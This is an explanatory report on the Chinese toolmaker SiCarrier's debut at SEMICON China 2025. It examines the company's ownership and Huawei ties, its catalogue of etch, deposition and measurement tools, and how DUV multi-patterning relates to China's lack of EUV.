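# SiCarrier's chipmaking tools at SEMICON China 2025

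## The company and what it announced in Shanghai

SiCarrier (新凯来, or Xinkailai) is a state-owned maker of chipmaking equipment based in Shenzhen, China. For its first few years it stayed almost entirely out of public view. In March 2025 it took a large booth at SEMICON China, the country's leading semiconductor trade fair, and presented a catalogue of about 30 machines, most of them named after Chinese mountains. The range covered most of the main kinds of equipment used in a fab (a chip factory), except lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Chinese fabs buy most of this equipment from a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms, whose governments restrict what they may sell to China. China's production of AI chips depends on the same suppliers, so a domestic company that could replace several of them at once would matter a good deal.

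### The fair

SEMICON China ran from 26 to 28 March 2025 at the Shanghai New International Expo Centre. SEMI (2025), the industry association that runs the fair, expected 1,300 exhibitors. A Chinese brokerage report, *SEMICON百舸争流，“黑马”新凯来入局* (2025), later put attendance at more than 160,000 trade visitors.

Stewart Randall, who heads the electronics practice at the consultancy Intralink, wrote in TechNode that more than 1,000 people seemed to surround SiCarrier's booth during the company's press conference, and that he had to fight to get near the front. Investors were also interested. Yicai Global (2025), a Chinese financial news service, reported that shares which traders associated with SiCarrier lifted the semiconductor sector on 27 and 28 March.

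On Thursday 27 March, Du Lijun, president of SiCarrier's process equipment line, gave a keynote speech. Process equipment alters the wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made; the company has a separate line for equipment that measures it. Du said that SiCarrier's tools for diffusion, etching and thin films already supported mass production and were ready for advanced logic and memory chips (Chen, 2025, *China’s new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions*). But in May, two people with knowledge of the business told the Reuters reporters Pan, Zhu and colleagues that most of the line-up was still under development.

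SiCarrier also advertised its products as "100 per cent domestically controllable". The claim is weaker than it sounds because, according to Yicai Global, it covers core components that SiCarrier obtained from strategic partners as well as those it developed itself.

Visitors probably saw photographs of SiCarrier's equipment and a sales brochure, which Chen quotes, rather than physical machines. *ASML is gradually getting competition in China* (All About Industries, 2025) is the only report that addresses this directly, and it describes photos of equipment and no real machines. The article is not very reliable, because it gives the wrong date for the last day of the fair and wrongly introduces SiCarrier as a lithography supplier. But Randall and Chen, who both reported from Shanghai, don't describe a physical machine either. Randall got his information about the company's etching equipment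 from a member of staff at the booth.

Chen Qi, an industry insider, argued in an interview with Yicai Global that a launch event at a fair means little, and that customers judge a tool in their own laboratories and on their own test lines.

### How a chip is made, and who sells the machines

A chip begins as a blank wafer, 300 mm across in modern plants, and the fab builds the circuit on it in layers. For each layer, a deposition tool first covers the wafer with a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator. Applied Materials, of California, leads much of the deposition market. According to Yicai Global, it holds 85 per cent of the market for physical vapour deposition (PVD), which knocks atoms off a solid target and onto the wafer. Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) forms the film from reacting gases. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) builds the film one layer of atoms at a time, and its strongest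 supplier is ASM of the Netherlands, a different company from ASML.

Lithography comes next. The fab coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive lacquer, usually in a machine from Tokyo Electron. The lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist through a mask. ASML, also Dutch, dominates this step, with Nikon and Canon of Japan far behind. A developer then washes away part of the resist, leaving the pattern.

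An etch tool then removes the film, usually with a plasma, wherever no resist protects it. Lam Research, another Californian firm, leads in etch. Metrology and inspection tools measure the film, check that the new pattern lines up with the one below, and look for defects. KLA, also of California, leads in these tools. The cycle repeats dozens of times for an advanced chip, so a small error in each pass can ruin the result.

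While making the transistors, the fab also grows new crystal on the silicon (epitaxy) and heats the wafer very briefly to bring the material into its working state. Applied Materials is the main supplier of tools for both steps.

According to Yicai Global's *Decoding the debut of the new Kailai SEMICON* (2025), etch and deposition tools each account for about 22 per cent of the value of front-end equipment (the machines that work on the wafer before packaging), lithography for 17 per cent and measurement for about 11 per cent. SiCarrier's tools were therefore aimed at segments worth more than half of the market, though it did not offer every tool within them.

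### Two companies and a city government

SiCarrier can refer to either of two legal entities, which press reports often confuse. The parent, Shenzhen SiCarrier Technologies, was founded in August 2021. Its subsidiary, Shenzhen SiCarrier Industry Machines, was founded in June 2022 and was the exhibitor in Shanghai. The confusion explains why sources disagree about when the company was founded. TrendForce's *Decoding SiCarrier* (2025), for example, gives the year as 2022.

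Yicai Global found in company records that Shenzhen Major Industrial Investment Group wholly owns a holding company, Shenzhen Shenxinheng Technology Investment, which in turn wholly owns SiCarrier's parent. The commission that manages the city's state assets is at the top of the chain, according to EEFocus' *新凯来,不止光刻机* (2025). SiCarrier is therefore a municipal company, but it has national connections. TrendForce, citing China's Securities Times, reported that SiCarrier's technology chief, Dai Jun, is also a board member of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and a supervisor of the second phase of the state's "Big Fund" for semiconductors.

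Randall names two of the investment group's other chip holdings, the contract chipmaker Peng Xin Wei and the memory maker SwaySure. He describes both as linked to Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms company that also designs China's leading AI chips. The group's own website lists SMIC's Shenzhen operation among the projects it has brought in or invested in. So the city owns SiCarrier and has also put money into several of its possible customers, which should make it easier for SiCarrier to find a fab willing to try its machines.

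SiCarrier has gathered a group of smaller firms around it. EEFocus lists Long Sight (measuring instruments), Qiyunfang (design software), Changguang Jizhi (optics) and Zhuhai Cornerstone (chemicals such as photoresist).

In May 2025 the city was preparing to bring in outside investors. One person told Pan and colleagues at Reuters that the city wanted to raise about $2.8 billion by selling roughly a quarter of a SiCarrier unit at a valuation of 80 billion yuan ($11 billion). The unit, whose name Reuters could not learn, would not include the company's lithography assets.

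### The connection to Huawei

Huawei does not appear in that chain of ownership. The evidence linking Huawei to SiCarrier concerns people and origins, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

The strongest evidence of the company's ties to Huawei concerns Li Zhoujian, president of SiCarrier's metrology and inspection line. Li is a Huawei veteran and, Chen reported in March 2025, a current member of Huawei's Representatives' Commission, which acts for the employees who hold Huawei's shares. It would be odd for someone with no continuing tie to Huawei to hold that seat.

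The reports agree on SiCarrier's origins, but none cites a document. Industry executives told Pan and colleagues that SiCarrier was formed out of a Huawei unit that made semiconductor tools. Yicai Global names the unit as Huawei's "Starlight Engineering Division" without giving a source. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025) also refers to Huawei's "technological legacy" at the company.

The claim about current staff is weaker because it rests on one unnamed source, who told Pan and colleagues that Huawei has seconded several employees to SiCarrier from HiSilicon, its chip design arm. According to a press report reposted on the SemiWiki forum, the two companies work closely to identify problems that arise when tools are used in real production.

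However, Huawei told Reuters that it is not affiliated with SiCarrier, which did not respond to Reuters's questions. Huawei's statement is consistent with the evidence if "affiliated" refers to ownership, since Huawei holds no visible stake, but it is much harder to reconcile with the evidence if Huawei meant to deny any close relationship. Some Chinese chipmakers evidently believe the two companies are close, since they worry that their trade secrets could reach Huawei through SiCarrier's tools.

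### The US Entity List

The US government added both SiCarrier companies to its Entity List less than four months before SiCarrier's debut. Nobody may export goods covered by US export rules to a listed organisation without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entities, including the two companies, with effect from 2 December 2024, and appeared in the Federal Register on 5 December. It lists the subsidiary under the name Shenzhen Xinkailai Industrial Machinery.

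The Bureau said it listed the two SiCarrier companies and eight other firms because they "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to support the Chinese government's goal of making advanced chips at home for military modernisation. In the same notice, it listed Naura, China's largest toolmaker, and many other equipment firms because it found that they aid the development or production of chips for military use. For SiCarrier, the notice records only a risk. It contains no allegation that Huawei owns or controls the company, and no evidence that an outsider could use to check the judgement.

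The eight other firms include SwaySure, Changguang Jizhi and Zhuhai Cornerstone. EEFocus places the last two, an optics company and a chemicals company, in SiCarrier's group. The Bureau set a presumption of denial for the two SiCarrier companies, meaning it will normally refuse a licence. It also imposed a rule on SwaySure, but not on the two SiCarrier companies, that extends the licence requirement to additional foreign-made equipment. Even so, the listing cut SiCarrier off from most American components. The slogan about domestic control therefore has a practical side, since the company had little choice but to look elsewhere for its parts.

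### Five products or thirty

Press reports from the week of the fair differ widely on how many products SiCarrier launched. *SiCarrier rolls out 5 chip tools at SEMICON China 2025* (Li, 2025) and TrendForce put the number at five, Chen at about 30, and Yicai Global and EEFocus at 31.

The low figure, five, is the number of tool families. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ firm makes impressive debut at semiconductor fair* (2025) lists them: epitaxy, ALD, PVD, etch and CVD. Each family includes two or three models, and the list omits heat treatment tools and all measuring equipment.

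The best guide to SiCarrier's full catalogue is *SEMICON China 2025 动态跟踪报告*, in which Ping An Securities analysts Chen and Xu (2025) went through the company's brochure item by item. Their list has 30 entries, 17 for process tools and 13 for measurement and testing tools.

| Kind of tool | Series name | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy | Emeishan | 3 |
| Rapid heat treatment | Sanqingshan | 3 |
| Etch | Wuyishan | 3 |
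| PVD | Putuoshan | 3 |
| CVD | Changbaishan | 2 |
| ALD | Alishan | 3 |
| Wafer defect inspection | Yuelushan, Danxiashan, Penglaishan | 3 |
| Alignment between layers | Tianmenshan | 2 |
| X-ray measurement | Chibishan | 3 |
| Atomic force microscope | Yimengshan | 1 |
| Inspection of blank masks | Moganshan | 1 |
| Electrical testing | RATE | 3 |

The figure of 13 has some independent support, as Yicai Global reported that SiCarrier had earlier announced it had developed 13 types of measurement product. It is unclear where the thirty-first tool comes from. Chen and Xu write of "more than thirty" machines but itemise exactly 30, so the difference may just be loose counting.

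Yicai Global and the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission both credit SiCarrier with new equipment for coating wafers with photoresist and developing it. Chen and Xu's itemised list includes no such machine, so it should not count as part of the catalogue.

Later coverage contains a more serious error. In March 2026, TrendForce reported that SiCarrier had stayed away from that year's fair and that Long Sight and Qiyunfang had come instead. The same report said SiCarrier had made its 2025 debut with a "lithography tool series named after well-known mountains", but no such series existed. The mistake probably goes back to the week of the 2025 fair, when Chinese social media linked SiCarrier with a "big breakthrough in lithography machines" and TrendForce's *China’s SiCarrier’s Bold Roadmap* (2025) relayed a report that the company claimed to have built such a machine. The closest things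 to lithography in the brochure are the Tianmenshan and Moganshan tools, neither of which can print a circuit. The Tianmenshan tools check whether a new pattern lines up with the last one after the resist has been developed. The Moganshan tool looks for flaws in masks before they have a pattern.

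## What each tool is claimed to do

SiCarrier's brochure, which Chen and Xu transcribed, describes each tool by its job, the materials it handles and the design of its chamber or optics. SiCarrier also announced the tools on its WeChat account, but TrendForce relayed little more from that announcement than the names of five series. The descriptions show which steps of chipmaking SiCarrier wants to take over from foreign suppliers, but they contain almost no performance figures, so they are much less useful for judging how well the tools work.

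Most of the process tools are for building transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Current flows from a transistor's source to its drain through a silicon channel, and a voltage on the gate next to the channel switches the current on or off. Chips pair two types, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite voltages. Since the mid-2010s most advanced chips have used FinFETs, in which the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three sides of it. In the newer gate-all-around design, the gate surrounds the channel. Yicai Global reported that SiCarrier's range supports both designs, as well as older flat transistors.

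### Epitaxy and heat treatment

An Emeishan epitaxy tool heats one wafer at a time in a low-pressure chamber and feeds in gases that break down on the hot surface. Atoms from the gases then line up with the crystal underneath. Emeishan 1 grows silicon-germanium containing boron, for the source and drain of p-type transistors. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so this crystal squeezes the channel, which lets current flow more easily. Emeishan 2 grows silicon containing phosphorus, for n-type transistors. Emeishan 3 grows material for the channel itself, including the stacks of thin alternating layers needed for gate-all-around transistors.

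SiCarrier claims that controlling heat and gas flow separately in several zones makes the film more even, and that small chambers cut running costs. It is not the first Chinese company in this field. In its annual report for 2023, quoted by Yicai Global, Naura said it had shipped more than 1,000 epitaxy chambers, though that total includes equipment for power chips and compound semiconductors.

The Sanqingshan tools heat wafers. Fabs add small amounts of other elements (dopants) to silicon so that it conducts, and heat then moves the dopant atoms into their proper places in the crystal. If the heating lasts too long, the atoms spread and blur the edges of the transistor. Sanqingshan 2 therefore heats the wafer quickly to a peak temperature and cools it at once. In SiCarrier's design, the heat comes from behind the wafer, and a magnetic lift moves the wafer up and down. Sanqingshan 3 can also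 hold a steady temperature, and it cools the wafer with helium. Sanqingshan 1 grows very thin, dense silicon oxide. Chen and Xu record no design features for it.

### Etch

A plasma is a gas of charged and highly reactive particles. The charged particles knock atoms off the surface, while the reactive ones combine with the material to form a gas that the pump carries away. The right mix of the two processes depends on the material. The brokerage analyst Zhang Yimin (2022) notes in *精雕细刻筑产业基石* that etching silicon, insulators and metals involves somewhat different principles and methods, which makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market. Three suppliers held 91 per cent of the market in 2021.

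SiCarrier's three Wuyishan etchers split the work along these lines:

- Wuyishan 1 etches insulators such as silicon oxide. It makes its plasma between two plates, which drives charged particles hard and straight down, as deep narrow holes require. SiCarrier says that the gap between the plates can change from one step to the next.
- Wuyishan 3 etches silicon, silicon-germanium and titanium nitride, including fins and gates. A coil makes the plasma, so the fab can adjust the plasma's density separately from the force of the impacts. The chuck that holds the wafer has about a hundred temperature zones.
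- Wuyishan 5 relies mainly on uncharged reactive particles (radicals), which work by chemistry and not by impact. It can therefore remove one material while leaving the one beside it almost untouched.

Each can carry six process chambers. The numbers 1, 3 and 5 come from the detailed part of Chen and Xu's report and match Yicai Global's list. In their summary, Chen and Xu number the same tools 1, 2 and 3.

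Wuyishan 5 may matter most for future chips. In *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结*, the brokerage analysts 周 and 李 (2026) expect gate-all-around transistors and taller stacks of memory cells to increase the need for highly selective etching and atomic layer deposition.

Staff at the booth told Randall that SiCarrier's etching equipment was similar to Applied Materials tools such as the Sym3. Applied sells the Sym3 for etching silicon and other conductors, so the comparison makes most sense for Wuyishan 3. Both tools have a symmetrical chamber that lets gas flow out quickly and evenly, but a chamber's shape is fairly easy to imitate. Fabs pay for the same result on every part of every wafer, month after month, and Randall reports no figures from the staff on that. He writes that many questions remain about SiCarrier's actual performance.

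EEFocus claims that the Wuyishan series is ten times as accurate as existing platforms. It gives no source and doesn't say which platforms or what kind of accuracy it means, so there is little reason to rely on the claim.

### Thin films

The Putuoshan tools deposit metals by PVD. In this method, metal atoms travel in roughly straight lines, so they pile up at the mouth of a narrow hole and leave its walls bare. Putuoshan 1 lays flat films, so it avoids this problem. Putuoshan 2 makes the metal contacts to transistors, and Putuoshan 3 lines the holes and trenches for copper wiring. SiCarrier says the latter two tools give a large share of the metal atoms an electric charge, so the tools can steer them down into the hole.

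ALD coats deep holes better but more slowly. The tool lets in a gas that sticks to the surface in a single layer, then clears out the excess. It then lets in a second gas that reacts with that layer, and repeats the cycle until the film is thick enough. Alishan 1 uses a plasma to help the reaction and deposits insulators, including the films that fabs use in multi-patterning. SiCarrier says it made the chamber small so that the tool can switch gases quickly. Alishan 2 deposits layers of aluminium oxide and aluminium nitride that are meant to stop a later etch. Alishan 3 deposits the thin metal layers inside a transistor's gate.

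Changbaishan 1 is a CVD tool for thicker insulating films and has the longest list of materials in the catalogue. Changbaishan 3 deposits cobalt and tungsten, mainly to fill small holes and cap copper wires.

The wording of these entries may not be fully reliable. Three of the features listed for Alishan 2 match those for Changbaishan 1 almost word for word. One is a precise radio-frequency system, which drives a plasma, but Chen and Xu class Alishan 2 as a thermal tool, and a purely thermal process needs no plasma. Either the tool also has a plasma mode or someone copied the text from one entry to the other.

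### Inspection and measurement

| Tool | How it works | What SiCarrier says it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Yuelushan | Takes images of the wafer in deep ultraviolet light | Broken or bridged lines, residue and scratches on patterned wafers |
| Danxiashan | Shines a laser on the wafer and collects the light that defects scatter | Random defects on patterned wafers, including just after the resist is developed |
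| Penglaishan | Scans a spinning wafer with a laser | Particles on bare or evenly coated wafers, and daily checks on other tools |
| Tianmenshan DBO | Measures how test marks in two layers diffract light | Alignment between layers |
| Tianmenshan IBO | Compares the positions of test marks in an image | Alignment between layers |
| Chibishan XPS | Knocks electrons out of the surface with X-rays and measures their energy | Thickness and composition of ultra-thin films |
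| Chibishan XRD | Measures the angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays | Crystal quality, for example after epitaxy |
| Chibishan XRF | Makes atoms emit X-rays that are typical of their element | Thickness and composition of metal and glass films |
| Yimengshan | Traces the surface with a very fine tip | Roughness, steps and hollows |
| Moganshan | Collects light that defects scatter from a mask blank | Particles, pits and scratches on masks before patterning |
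| RATE-CP, KGD and FT | Apply high voltages and currents | Power chips as wafers, as single dies and as finished parts |

The RATE testers are for power devices, which switch large currents in equipment such as electric cars, so they have little to do with AI chips. RATE-CP is mainly for silicon carbide wafers. The other ten tools are more relevant to AI chips, because a fab has to find its defects to raise its yield, and alignment errors are especially harmful when it has to print one layer in several exposures.

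Chinese suppliers have long been weak in this area. Their share of the measurement sector was 0.61 per cent in 2019 and 4.34 per cent in 2023, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in *China's Semiconductor Rising Star SiCarrier Unveils Chipmaking Devices to Break Foreign Monopoly*.

SiCarrier's range also lacks electron-beam tools, which fabs use to see defects too small for optical inspection and to measure line widths. AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching tools, said in a December 2024 announcement quoted by Yicai Global that electron-beam inspection was one of China's weak points and urgently needed a first breakthrough.

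### One transistor, step by step

The table follows a single FinFET from bare silicon to copper wiring to show how much of the process the catalogue covers. It is greatly simplified, and it matches tools to steps by the uses that Chen and Xu list or, in a few places, by the materials alone.

| Step | SiCarrier's tools | No tool listed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the fins and fill the gaps between them with oxide | Changbaishan 1 (hard mask), Wuyishan 3 (etch), Alishan 1 (fill) | Resist coating, lithography, wet cleaning, polishing |
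| Dope the silicon under the transistor | Sanqingshan 3 (anneal) | Resist coating, lithography, ion implantation |
| Build a dummy gate, a placeholder that survives the hot steps | Changbaishan 1 (silicon film), Wuyishan 3 (etch) | Resist coating, lithography |
| Hollow out the source and drain and regrow them | Wuyishan 5 (etch), Emeishan 1 and 2 (epitaxy) | Resist coating, lithography, wet cleaning |
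| Anneal the source and drain | Sanqingshan 2 | Ion implantation, where the fab adds more dopant |
| Cover the transistor with insulator, expose the dummy gate and remove it | Changbaishan 1 (insulator), Wuyishan 5 (removal) | Polishing, wet cleaning |
| Build the metal gate in the empty space | Alishan 3 (metal layers and tungsten fill) | Polishing |
| Make contacts to the source and drain | Wuyishan 1 (holes), Putuoshan 2 (titanium lining), Changbaishan 3 (cobalt or tungsten fill) | Resist coating, lithography, wet cleaning, polishing |
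| Add copper wiring, layer by layer | Changbaishan 1 (insulator), Wuyishan 1 (trenches), Putuoshan 3 (lining and first copper), Changbaishan 3 (cobalt cap) | Resist coating, lithography, wet cleaning, electroplating, polishing |

SiCarrier has a tool for every etch in this sequence and for nearly every film. But the anneal is the only row a fab could complete with SiCarrier's tools alone, and some versions of the anneal would also need an implanter.

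In a modern transistor, a film of hafnium oxide or a similar material separates the metal gate from the channel. SiCarrier lists a tool to cap this film (Alishan 3) and one to anneal it (Sanqingshan 2), but Chen and Xu's transcription does not identify a tool that deposits it. Alishan 1 is the most likely candidate because its list of materials is open-ended.

SiCarrier advertises Putuoshan 3, a PVD tool, for filling holes with metal. In the usual copper process, however, PVD lays down only a thin first coat and electroplating supplies the rest, so Putuoshan 3 does not make up for the lack of electroplating.

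### How much of the process SiCarrier covers

Press reports made the range sound more complete than this. Randall wrote that SiCarrier showed "almost every other type of equipment" apart from lithography, and Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full-spectrum of chipmaking equipment* said it had almost all types of wafer processing tool. TechPowerUp's *Chinese SiCarrier Shows a Complete Silicon Manufacturing Flow* (2025) said the tools covered every stage. According to TrendForce, the Chinese outlet Jiemian claimed that SiCarrier had developed products for all segments of front-end equipment.

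TechPowerUp's and Jiemian's claims are wrong if they refer to the catalogue. "Almost every" is also an overstatement. Yicai Global, citing a Chinese research institute, lists seven main types of front-end equipment: lithography, etch, cleaning, ion implantation, deposition, polishing and measurement. SiCarrier's catalogue covers three of them (etch, deposition and measurement) and adds heat treatment. The range is impressive for its depth within those three types.

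A Chinese fab could fill several of SiCarrier's gaps with other domestic tools. The same institute rates China's own supply of cleaning equipment as fairly strong and sees major progress in polishing. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* describes ACM Research, whose Shanghai subsidiary exhibited at the fair, as a supplier of advanced cleaning and plating equipment. Gaps in lithography, resist coating and ion implantation would be harder to fill, because the institute considers domestic supply weak in those areas. It also rates measurement as weak, so SiCarrier's ten inspection and measuring tools, if they work, may be a more valuable addition than another Chinese etcher.

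SiCarrier's subsidiaries do not fill the gaps. Neither Chen and Xu nor Yicai Global lists a tool called Qiyun, though Qiyunfang's name could suggest one in the mountain series, after Mount Qiyun in Anhui province. Qiyunfang released two products at a trade fair in October 2025, both design programs, one for drawing circuit diagrams and the other for circuit boards, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Long Sight showed an oscilloscope there, an instrument that displays electrical signals. SiCarrier itself launched nothing new at the fair, according to DQIndia's *SiCarrier subsidiaries reportedly launch China's fully-independent EDA, 3nm test equipment*.

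### Claims without numbers

SiCarrier claims "high throughput", "high uniformity" and "high sensitivity", but Chen and Xu's transcription lacks the figures a fab would want when choosing a tool. For etch and deposition tools, it doesn't give the number of wafers processed per hour, the variation across the wafer or the number of particles left behind. For inspection tools, it doesn't give the smallest defect the tool reliably finds. The numbers SiCarrier does provide are mostly counts of parts, such as the ten main chambers of Putuoshan 3. The nearest thing to a specification is the range of the Yimengshan microscope, from below a nanometre to a millimetre, which is given without a margin of error.

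Even a modest facility can publish a performance figure that customers can check. On its *Wet Cleaning & Etching* page, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's clean room offers a 300 nm silicon nitride film on a 6-inch wafer, with thickness varying by less than 3 per cent. That would not impress a modern fab, but SiCarrier's sales brochure gives no such figures. Toolmakers often keep detailed results for customers, so the omission doesn't suggest that SiCarrier's tools perform badly, but it prevents outsiders from comparing them with other companies' tools.

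Naura gave slightly more detail a year later. TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026) reports that Naura's new etcher can make features several hundred times as deep as they are wide, with variation on the scale of an angstrom (a tenth of a nanometre). AMEC described its new etcher as a tool for logic chips at 5 nm and below. These are also manufacturers' claims, but they are specific enough to test.

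SiCarrier's brochure often refers to "advanced process nodes" and "future advanced nodes" but does not identify any, according to Tom's Hardware. The node figures in the press came from other sources. TrendForce cites the Chinese portal Sina as giving a range of 28 nm to 5 nm for the CVD tools and suggesting that the ALD tools are for nodes below 5 nm. These figures may describe what such equipment is generally used for, and they are not evidence that a SiCarrier tool has made a 5 nm chip.

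### The claim of fully domestic parts

SiCarrier's slogan for the whole range is "100 per cent domestically controllable", but the brochure makes narrower claims for particular tools. It describes the core parts of the Emeishan tools and the entire radio-frequency system of the Wuyishan etchers as under Chinese control. For several inspection tools, SiCarrier says it developed key parts itself, such as light sources, lenses or detectors. Chen and Xu's entries for the Putuoshan, Alishan and Changbaishan tools contain no comparable statement. Li Zhoujian, who runs the measurement line, said that the core components of its tools were fully localised (Chen quotes him from a Chinese trade outlet).

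These statements all come from SiCarrier, and none includes a list of parts or suppliers. "Core" is also vague, since a tool can have a Chinese light source and still depend on foreign valves, pumps or sensors. A shortage of any of these would stop production. The claim is most surprising for the inspection tools, because seven months after the fair EEFocus still counted high-end optics and precision measuring instruments among the parts for which China relied heavily on foreign suppliers. If SiCarrier does make its own, that would be a bigger achievement than most of the tools in the catalogue, and a customer could confirm it by opening up a tool.

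## The missing lithography machine and the route around EUV

SiCarrier's catalogue has no machine that prints circuit patterns. The finest patterns come from EUV machines, which only ASML sells and which it is not allowed to sell to China. Chinese fabs therefore print their most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, which shine 193 nm light through a layer of water. The fabs then use deposition and etching to make the patterns finer than that light can print. This technique, called multi-patterning, is the main reason a catalogue of deposition and etch tools could matter for AI chips.

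### The limit set by light

A standard formula gives the finest pattern of lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. It reaches 1.35 in immersion machines, because water bends light more than air does. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resist, the mask and the angle of the light. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives its physical limit as 0.25. With a more practical value of 0.28, immersion DUV gives:

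0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

The lines are therefore about 80 nm apart. According to SemiAnalysis, the tightest metal wiring in TSMC's 5 nm process (the "5 nm" is only a label) has a pitch of 28 nm, or a half-pitch of 14 nm. No immersion machine can print wiring that tight in one exposure, even at the physical limit. EUV machines can, because their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in immersion machines.

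### Dividing the pitch with films and etching

Self-aligned double patterning puts two lines where the machine printed one. Starting from a pitch of 80 nm, it works like this:

1. The lithography machine prints lines 40 nm wide, and an etch trims them to 20 nm. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. An ALD tool coats everything with a film 20 nm thick, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor between them. A thin wall, or spacer, remains on each side of every mandrel.
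4. A selective etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers. Each mandrel had two, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. Another etch copies the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the new lines as mandrels. The fab trims them from 20 nm to 10 nm, coats them with a 10 nm film and again keeps only the side walls. This leaves four lines for each one printed, at a pitch of 20 nm. To reach TSMC's 28 nm pitch, a fab could start with lines at a 112 nm pitch, which an immersion machine can print comfortably. According to TechPowerUp, SMIC most likely used double patterning for its 7 nm chips and would need quadruple patterning at 5 nm.

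In this method the thickness of a film sets the width of a line, so much of the accuracy depends on the deposition and etch tools rather than the lithography machine. A small error in those steps spoils the pattern. For example, if the fab trims the first mandrels to 22 nm instead of 20 nm, the gaps alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm. SiCarrier's Alishan, Wuyishan and Tianmenshan tools are for the film, etch and alignment work that multi-patterning requires.

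But these tools can only partly replace EUV. Spacers form simple parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures. Each exposure must line up with the pattern already on the wafer. heise online's *7 nanometers* notes that ASML's machines can align a wafer to within a few atoms. Multi-patterning still requires a very good immersion machine, and it takes up more of that machine's time.

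### What "5 nm with DUV" means

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that SiCarrier had received a Chinese patent on quadruple patterning in late 2023. The patent describes a way to reach some of the dimensions of 5 nm chips with DUV. Pan and colleagues later reviewed 92 Chinese patents filed by the two SiCarrier companies and found multi-patterning methods among them. They write that SiCarrier has promoted the technique as a solution to China's lack of EUV. At the time of the Shanghai fair, Lee and Li's *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips as SMIC's yield stalls* described the company's new tools as "5nm-capable".

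The claim that these methods can produce lines about as fine as those on a 5 nm chip is plausible, as the arithmetic above shows. But it doesn't mean that SiCarrier has made such a chip, that a fab could do so at a reasonable yield, or that China could do without foreign lithography. The South China Morning Post described quadruple patterning as a possible route to 5 nm chips using lithography machines from ASML and Japanese suppliers such as Nikon.

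Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, told Pan and colleagues that multi-patterning is prone to errors and lowers yields because it adds manufacturing steps. Small losses compound quickly. Suppose that a fab adds 100 steps and that each one ruins a fixed share of the chips that were still good:

| Loss at each added step | Chips that survive all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent |
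| 0.5 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a fab would hesitate to use an unproven etcher in such a process. A fab can lose a large share of its output if a tool is slightly worse than its foreign rival.

TSMC used multi-patterning for its first 7 nm chips, but Intel had serious problems for a long time with a comparable process that also avoided EUV, according to heise online. According to an analysis on SemiWiki, two rounds of DUV printing and etching cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. But that comparison covers only the cost of making the pattern, while Hutcheson's objection is about how many of the finished chips work. SemiAnalysis considers quadruple patterning the economic limit for a generation of DUV machines.

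### Evidence from the Kirin 9030

The best evidence of how far this route has taken China is Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights analysts who took the chip apart report in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC made it with DUV on its N+3 process, and they consider it production quality. In *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap*, Li and Yang (2026) call N+3 the third generation of SMIC's 7 nm class. They report that some of the chip's wiring has a tighter pitch than the wiring in a chip made on Intel's much newer 18A process.

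That comparison makes SMIC look better than it is. Intel's 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for wiring on the front, and pitch alone is a poor guide to a chip's performance. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) found that the Kirin 9030 was denser than its predecessors but significantly less efficient than its foreign competitors.

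TechInsights doesn't expect N+3 to be viable for data-centre AI chips. The process is new, DUV has its limits, and AI chips are much larger than phone chips, so a random defect is more likely to land on one. For example, if 61 per cent of one-square-centimetre chips work, only about 5 per cent (0.61 to the sixth power) of chips six times as large would work, because all six square centimetres must be free of defects. Real yields would probably be better, since defects tend to cluster and chipmakers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip, but the disadvantage is still severe.

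TechInsights' doubts are about N+3, and China already makes AI chips with DUV multi-patterning on less demanding processes. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) cites a September 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers used ASML's DUV machines to produce Huawei's Ascend AI processors. It is less clear how much further multi-patterning can go at a bearable cost. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that China has come close to the 5 nm class, but that experts think further advances are unlikely to make economic sense. Frank Rohmund, a Zeiss executive, takes a similar view in Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*, though Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines and so has an interest in the matter.

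The teardowns don't show whose tools SMIC used, so they are not evidence that SiCarrier's equipment works. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* attributes SMIC's fine patterns to ASML equipment. Fortune (2024) reported that American tools had helped make an earlier Huawei chip, used in the Mate 60 Pro phone.

### SiCarrier's own lithography work

SiCarrier left lithography out of its catalogue but is active in the field. The think tank CSIS, in *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, says that the company is reportedly developing lithography machines for 28 nm production. Pan and colleagues found components for DUV lithography among its patents. SiCarrier also appears to have had lithography assets in 2025, since Shenzhen's city government kept them out of that year's fundraising.

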